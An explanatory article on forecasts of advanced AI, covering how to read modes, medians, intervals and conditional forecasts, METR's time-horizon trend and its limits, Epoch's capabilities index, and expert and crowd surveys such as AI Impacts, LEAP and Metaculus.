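# Forecasts of advanced AI: tendencies, ranges, scenarios and single outcomes

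## What a forecast can claim

Forecasts of advanced AI attempt to predict when machines will match or overtake people at mental work, and how quickly things will change after that. Survey teams, prediction markets, AI companies and a few small research groups publish them. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

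Because the name is so loose, forecasters often predict when narrower milestones will be reached. The large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines two others. An automated coder (AC) exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on AIs than on the best human researchers.

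People often repeat a forecaster's most likely year for an event as the year it will happen. When the forecaster later moves the date, the public hears that the prediction failed. This happened to AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median estimate was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

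In December 2025, the group published a new model with later dates. Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said things would take longer than Kokotajlo had "initially predicted". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* more carefully called 2027 the most likely year, but it still compared that year with a different kind of figure and described the difference as a delay.

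The AI Futures Project responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several outlets had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output when all its inputs were set to middling values. They had also attributed the website's default numbers to Kokotajlo, though the inputs were his colleague Eli Lifland's. In a like-for-like comparison, the date by which Kokotajlo gave AGI even odds of arriving had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The outlets had correctly reported that he changed his mind but had misstated his earlier view. The group admitted that it had not reported its old even-odds dates very prominently.

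Forecasters blur the line too. In November 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is runaway progress that starts when AI does the work of improving AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted his sentence, and anyone who read only that sentence would think he had made a flat prediction.

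### The kinds of claim

A *single-outcome prediction* is a claim that one stated thing will happen, often by a stated date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to one in March 2025. It told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the passage and disputes it. The word "expect" allows for some doubt, but without a probability a reader can't tell whether Anthropic meant 55% or 95%.

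A *probability distribution* spreads 100% of probability over all the possible dates or outcomes. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These are three points on his distribution, and the remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

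An *interval* is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. Alexander's numbers imply a 50% interval from 2027 to 2045. A range without a stated chance is hard to use. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought the true figure could lie anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland's version, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter thezvi, was that METR "would not be surprised by" anything in that range. The first wording suggests hard limits and the second a looser range, but neither gives a percentage. This estimate concerns the present, but ranges of forecast dates can have the same problem.

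A *tendency* is a direction in which things move while stated conditions last, with no claim that the conditions will last. "AI systems finish longer and longer tasks as long as companies keep buying more computing power" states a tendency. If the companies stop buying next year, the sentence may still be true. Taken alone, METR's finding supports a claim of this kind, that Anthropic's research goes faster as long as the company can use its AI in that research. To forecast an intelligence explosion in 2027 from this, Kokotajlo needs further premises about how the speed-up leads to more speed-up and about nobody interrupting it.

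Some forecasters include such a premise in the claim itself. This makes it a *conditional forecast*, which holds only if a stated assumption is true. In the AI Futures Project's formal statement of November 2026, also in thezvi, its forecasters thought an SAR would likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That claim is much weaker than the sentence in the magazine.

A *scenario* describes a course of events and may or may not carry a probability. *AI 2027* is set in the year its lead author then thought most likely. The same group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, makes no such claim. It describes the world developing superintelligent AI slowly and openly over about a decade, and Kokotajlo argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it is a proposal and not a prediction. The two scenarios can look alike to a casual reader.

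A *scenario set* is a group of contrasting scenarios that planners create to test a plan against all of them. A ministry might describe one future in which AI progress stalls, another in which it continues at today's pace and a third in which AI automates AI research, then ask whether its plan for training workers makes sense in each. It can do this without deciding which future is most likely.

### One belief, several dates

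Much of the trouble with AI 2027 came from confusing two ways of summarizing a distribution as a single date. An invented example shows how far apart the two dates can be.

Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster writes down her beliefs about when some milestone will arrive. The number of years until then follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. The shape suits the problem, because the milestone can't arrive before today but might take many decades, and a lognormal curve starts at zero, rises quickly to a peak and then trails off slowly to the right. Two numbers fix it: the median *m*, here 5 years, and the spread σ (sigma), here 0.7. The other figures follow:

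- mode = *m* × e^(−σ²) = 5 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 years
- mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × 1.28 ≈ 6.4 years
- 80% interval = *m* × e^(±1.28σ) ≈ 2 to 12 years

| | Date | Chance of arrival by then | Chance of arrival in the one-year window around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | spring 2028 | 24% | 14% |
| Median | April 2030 | 50% | 11% |
| Mean | late summer 2031 | 64% | 8% |

All three dates describe the same belief. The *mode* is the single most likely date, where the curve is highest, but even that date may be unlikely. The mode also doesn't show how flat the peak is. In this example, 2027, 2028 and 2029 get about 13%, 14% and 13%, so knowing that 2028 is the most likely year is of very little use.

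The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It doesn't depend on how far the curve stretches beyond that date. If every arrival after 2045 came a century later, the median would stay in April 2030, but the mean, the average over all the possible dates, would be much later. The mean would be infinite if she gave even a 1% chance to the milestone never arriving, which makes it an awkward summary for AI dates.

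None of these is a prediction that the milestone will arrive in the year named. Our forecaster calls 2028 the most likely year, but she also thinks there is an 86% chance that the milestone will fall outside the one-year window around her mode. Someone who reports her as saying "it will happen in 2028" is attributing to her a claim she thinks is probably false. Her 80% interval, from spring 2027 to the middle of 2037, is a better guide to what she believes.

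A forecaster might give a reporter her mode, 2028, in one interview and her median, 2030, in the next. The reporter could then write that she has pushed her forecast back two years, even though she has not changed her mind.

A forecast should also change as time passes. If the milestone hasn't been reached by April 2028, the forecaster has to drop the part of her curve before that date and move her median from April 2030 to about the middle of 2031, even if she has learned nothing else.

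That effect doesn't excuse every revision. It would have shifted her median by only a few days over the nine months between AI 2027 and the January 2026 headlines. The AI Futures Project's dates moved because its forecasters changed their model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the earlier model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. A change like that can reasonably be held against the old model.

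### Four questions for any forecast

It helps to ask exactly what the forecaster predicts, how likely she thinks it is, what she assumes will stay fixed, and what observation would count against her forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that a forecast might be about. First, a capability comes to exist, probably inside the company that developed it. Next, it is deployed in widely used products and workflows. Later still, societal transformation begins, when AI measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labour impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

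It is unclear how long the gaps between these stages will last. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own roll-out. Alexander gives even odds that fewer than 10 years will pass between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* half of them. Adding 10 years to his AGI median of 2034 puts the second stage around 2044, though medians don't strictly add up.

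AC and SAR are both capability milestones, and both concern what one company would choose to do. An SAR could exist for months before anyone outside the company used it. HLMI is also a capability milestone, but it has two definitions. The one given earlier requires machines to do every task, while an older one requires only that they carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues use both. Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised. They report medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor", both from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. They attribute the 69-year gap in one place to the time that economic deployment takes, and in another to how the question is framed. Quoting either year without the milestone's definition leaves out most of the information.

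Stating forecasts as probabilities often shrinks a disagreement. The AI Futures Project called an SAR in 2027 likely, given no slowdown. Mowshowitz disagreed and put it under 50%, "but not so far under". Their estimates could be 55% and 45%, and hardly any practical decision would depend on a difference that small.

The assumptions are easier to miss, because forecasters often leave them unsaid. Sarma and colleagues do say that their analysis largely assumes investment and improvement will continue on the current path, though at varying rates. They also list what could break that path, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash and government regulation. When a forecast is explicitly conditional, the reader has to judge how probable the condition is. Say a forecaster gives 60% to an SAR in 2027 if nobody slows development down. A reader may agree with the forecaster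 about the technology, but think there is a 70% chance that nobody will slow it down and that a slowdown would rule out an SAR that year. That reader should put the overall probability at 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, which makes an SAR in 2027 less likely than not.

The evidence that would count against a forecast depends on its kind. Anthropic's statement of March 2025 will have been wrong if the spring of 2027 passes without an AI of the kind it described. A forecast of a tendency is weakened if the movement stops while the conditions still hold. A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true, so if governments do slow AI down in 2027, the absence of an SAR at the end of that year will not show that the AI Futures Project was mistaken. A scenario that carries no probability can't fail in this way, and a reader has to judge it by whether it helps anyone plan.

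A distribution is harder to refute, since it gives nearly every outcome some probability, but an observation can still surprise the forecaster. In the invented example, arrival before spring 2027 and arrival after the middle of 2037 each have a 10% chance. Kokotajlo had a bigger surprise in 2026, when benchmark scores and other measures sped up in ways that, by Mowshowitz's account, he had given about a 4% chance. This didn't refute his earlier distribution, since events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, but it was good evidence that the distribution put too much probability on late dates, and he moved his dates.

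People who expect AGI only in the distant future can also name such observations. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would require rethinking the slower scenarios: AI systems that complete multi-week software projects on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both could happen long before the date anyone forecasts for AGI.

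## Extending measured trends

The most direct way to forecast AI is to measure it repeatedly and extend the trend. The most commonly extended trend comes from the nonprofit METR, where Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Benchmark scores had been rising for years, but it was hard to say what a higher score meant in practice, so they measured AI by the length of the tasks it could complete. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

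### From tasks to a trend line

METR uses software tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. AI agents, models with tools such as the ability to run code, then attempt each task six times.

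To turn these passes and failures into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, which here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* × log₂ *T*)))

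*T* is the time a human takes to do the task, *a* is higher for more capable agents, and *b* sets how sharply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. The chance is 50% when *T* = 2^(*a*/*b*), which is the 50% horizon. A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a *b* of 0.6 would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes.

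METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on the data up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to fit an S-curve, but growth could still level off.

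A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's two hours are the time a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project would need, so someone who knows the code well might need much less.

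### The series and its weak points

The first five rows below come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger task suite with new estimates that METR (2026) released in January 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are those Lee (2026) took from METR's website in April for *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
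|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

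The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. METR's David Rein warned at the time that the measurement was extremely noisy. When METR added Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

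In March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The choice of tasks matters more than that correction. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

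One reanalysis suggests that the doubling time in METR's series is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor changes the horizons but not how quickly they double. The doubling time would be affected if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

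Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent speed of progress in 2023 and 2024 may be due to how time horizons are measured.

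In November 2026, METR published a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, with results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that paper's main figures from the news site The Information: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier series.

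### One series, several dates

Suppose someone wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. From 16 hours that takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. METR's January release gives three doubling times, depending on where the fit begins:

| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from mid-March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 301 days | January 2027 |
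| 2023 | 131 days | 443 days | about June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 665 days | January 2028 |

So the same chart supports dates a year apart, and the gap grows the further the trend is extended. A horizon of a working year is another 3.6 doublings away, and the fastest and slowest rates give dates for it that are about two years apart.

Forecasters can't choose between the rates on statistical grounds alone. The full series has the most data, but its early models could barely write code, and METR had to carry over their horizons from its older suite. The fit from 2024 describes the current generation of models best, but in those years companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. They could do this quickly because they had been spending little on it. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, they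 can't keep multiplying that share, and the horizon may go back to growing more slowly. Someone who extends the 89-day rate is assuming that another source of progress will then sustain it.

The starting point is uncertain too. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling time, which is three months at the fastest rate and more than six at the slowest. If instead GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of one 40-hour week at its release in September, and horizons double every 3.6 months from there, they reach a working month around April 2027.

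That still wouldn't be a date for AGI. A model that completes half of METR's month-long software tasks might be far from an automated coder, so forecasters have to argue for how the two are connected. The AI Futures Project does this with its AI Futures Model, which takes the time horizon as one of its inputs.

### A steadier yardstick

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from many benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests and add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set it by assigning fixed scores to two models, including 150 for GPT-5.

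Epoch estimates that the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos, which caused alarm when it appeared on METR's chart, was close to the trend on the ECI. Some of the jump on METR's chart may therefore have been specific to software, or noise.

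Each measure can also serve as a check on the other. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. At 16.4 points a year, it would double every 111 days, close to the 3.6 months in METR's new report. The agreement is encouraging but isn't independent evidence, because the rule is based on the models on METR's chart.

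Even on a steady index, the choice of models affects the measured trend. Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. When METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, it estimated that the company's pace had nearly doubled.

### Honest error bands

Most extended trend lines have no error bands, or bands that are too narrow. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. It accounts for random variation in tasks and test runs, but not for the chance that progress will speed up or slow down.

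In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wide the uncertainty bands should be for forecasts of the falling cost of technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with variance σ². A forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes estimates the drift by averaging them, then extends it *t* years ahead.

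She can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and because a random walk never returns to its old line, they add up to a variance of σ²*t*. She has also estimated the drift from only *m* shocks, so her estimate has a variance of σ²/*m*. That error repeats every year, so after *t* years it has grown *t*-fold and its variance *t*²-fold. Adding the two gives

error variance ≈ σ² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

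The first term dominates for short forecasts, but the second takes over once the forecaster looks further ahead than her data reach back. The band then widens almost in proportion to *t*, so someone with two years of data should have very little confidence in a forecast for 2030.

This example assumes that time horizons behave in the same way. It starts from 16 hours and the 89-day doubling time, uses two years of data, and sets a typical yearly shock at one doubling up or down, which is a guess for illustration. After one year, the central forecast is about 275 hours, with an 80% interval from roughly 90 to 800. After two years, it is about 4,700 hours, with an interval from 800 to 28,000, or five months to fourteen years of one person's work.

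Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on historical data for 53 technologies. For each past year, they used only the few years before it to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. The simplest version of the model understated the errors because years of unusually fast improvement tended to follow one another. After they allowed for this, the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the theory predicted, and very different technologies followed nearly the same pattern.

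This is better support than most forecasting methods have, but it only partly applies to AI. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, whereas a time horizon measures ability on a chosen set of tasks. They also left out technologies that showed no clear improvement, so their results are little help in estimating how often an improving technology stops improving. They could pool errors from dozens of histories, while METR has a single short series, and the way it was measured changed over time.

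### Horizons on real work

All these horizons were measured on tidy tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can mark every task, agents don't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks punish a mistake. Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, it expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend.

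Naam brought workplace data into this argument. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates on its own researchers' tasks from January to July, the most detailed data Naam had seen from inside an AI company. Google then released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI published an update in November. Naam calculates from these data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

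Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. METR expected some gap because an expert who knows the field can finish one of its tasks up to ten times faster than an outsider. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained in the Google and OpenAI comparisons.

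A constant gap would only postpone the dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at METR's post-2023 rate. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply, so the gap is widening.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures that complicate this. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of logistic curve to those two points for each month gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. The 80% figures are shaky because they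 describe tasks far shorter than those in the data. Still, both sides could be right. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, perhaps because the request was unclear or a tool broke. If so, METR's expectation that all reliability levels will improve together does not hold in the workplace.

The mix of tasks may also have changed. The iXBT article notes OpenAI's warning that staff may hand over different work as the agents improve. If researchers now give agents harder jobs of the same length, success rates understate the progress. Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

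METR's newest results support part of Naam's case. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best designs are now "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

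Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon does not mean people should hand an AI two days of work. His claim that growth is slower in the workplace rests on a few months of data from one company, less than METR had when it fitted its first trend line. Testing that claim would take another year of such reports, with a fixed mix of tasks.

### What the line assumes about people

METR's chart plots AI progress against time, but that progress depends on investors putting up money, chip factories delivering, companies building data centres, and researchers deciding to train larger models. Extending the line assumes that they will all carry on. It may even assume that they will do more each year, because spending rose steeply during the years the trend covers. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of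 Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, a year of flat budgets would slow progress below the trend, even without a new law or a technical barrier.

According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into chips and data centres partly in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising, and they compete for the longest time horizon.

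In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The chip industry came to use this forecast, known as Moore's law, as a schedule. A chipmaker can't use smaller transistors until other companies have the right machines, materials and design software ready, so from the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps that set out what everyone had to deliver and when. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had a strong reason to keep to it too.

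Keeping chip density on trend took more and more effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that doubling it had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend held because companies kept hiring them. Someone who extended it in 1975 would have forecast well, but only because companies kept increasing their budgets for the next four decades. By 2016, when the industry published its last roadmap under the old international programme, the cost of new factories had left only a handful of companies making the most advanced chips.

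## Asking experts and crowds

METR can draw its chart because it can time people on tasks and check whether an AI completes them. Nobody has a similar measure of how close machines are to doing every task better than people, so forecasters who want a date for that usually ask people to guess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces this practice back to the 1950s Dartmouth conference that began AI research, where attendees answered a poll about future progress. The best-known guesses now come from a large survey of researchers, a standing panel and a website that anyone can join.

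### A survey, a panel and a website

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed everyone whose address they could find who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal the year before, and offered $50 for a response. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

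AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways and assigns each person to one of them at random. With fixed probabilities, the respondent says how many years it will take until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. With fixed years, she gives the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a slip from an early wave that the team kept for consistency.)

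Both versions give three points per person. The team fits a gamma curve to each person's points, similar in shape to the lognormal curve in the earlier example. It then averages the curves' probabilities for each year. People quote the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Averaging the years themselves wouldn't work, because some respondents wrote "never". Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the team entered this as 100 million years, and that the mean answer to one question was about 784,000 years. He also found that the gamma curve can distort individual answers, because it can pass exactly through two points but not always through three. One respondent gave a 90% chance for 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using more flexible curves, though, barely changed the average over all respondents.

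| Answers collected | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

"Full automation of labour" is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The last row comes from the survey wave AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. These are the newest figures in the series, but when the respondents answered, GPT-4 was the only model in METR's table that had been released.

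The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. It includes more than 300 experts, among them AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, so called because they forecast accurately in earlier geopolitical tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers about AGI from April and May 2026.

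Under the institute's strict definition, an AI counts as AGI if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces, and beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median was 80% for experts and about the same for superforecasters. They then estimated when this would happen if it happened at all. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

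It is easy to overlook that the experts' dates assume it happens at all. They give it an 80% chance of happening, and a 50% chance of happening by 2050 if it ever does, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same arithmetic gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which means the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough, because the median of one answer times the median of another isn't the median of the product.

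Asking panellists to predict one another's opinions has caused confusion before. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would say that the world of 2030 best matched a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The experts' average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a plain probability, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who expects 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" may herself think that rapid progress has almost no chance. The AGI question, unlike the earlier one, asks for a probability, but only of the panel agreeing.

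Metaculus is a forecasting website whose members compete for points. Members can change their forecasts at any time, and the site combines the forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. In its two main AGI questions, members forecast when a general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". For the easier question, a single system has to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a language test and a school maths exam, and learn an old video game. For the harder one, the requirements also include controlling a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, among other things.

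In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one, with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each. Sarma and colleagues note that by 2025, forecasts on these questions had already fallen from about 50 years ahead to about five, even where the milestone included robotics.

Metaculus members seem to expect AGI 10 to 18 years earlier than the researchers and LEAP's experts do, but they are forecasting a different milestone. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be worse at tax law than a good human lawyer, in which case it would not qualify as HLMI or as AGI by LEAP's definition.

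### The date between two camps

2042 is the year when the average of AI researchers' forecast curves for HLMI crosses 50%. It's possible that very few of the researchers expect HLMI in that particular year.

Imagine a survey of 100 experts in 2026. Fifty of them think that a milestone will most likely come around 2030. The other fifty think that today's methods are a dead end and centre their forecasts on 2090. Pooling them as AI Impacts does gives the last column:

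| Chance of arrival by | Early camp | Late camp | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2035 | 80% | 1% | 40.5% |
| 2040 | 90% | 2% | 46% |
| 2050 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 2070 | 98% | 18% | 58% |
| 2090 | 99% | 50% | 74.5% |

The pooled median is 2050, but the early camp gives only a 5% chance that the milestone arrives in the 2040s, and the late camp gives 3%. A newspaper that reported "experts expect the milestone by 2050" would be giving a date at the end of a decade in which all 100 experts think arrival is unlikely.

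The pooled median is also unstable. If ten people moved from the late camp to the early one, it would fall to about 2036, and if ten moved the other way, it would rise to 2070. Either change could be reported as a dramatic shift among experts, even though the other ninety people had not changed their minds.

The method of pooling also affects the result. AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he says he has very little confidence that it is better. In the invented survey, the median would match the majority's date, which would be 2030 with 51 early believers and 2090 with 51 late ones.

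Adamczewski found that respondents' views on HLMI varied widely but showed no strong split. Views on full automation of labour were more divided. In the 2023 wave, one large group gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100, while another gave probabilities near one. A middle date, such as the 2116 reported for full automation, is least informative when opinion is split this way.

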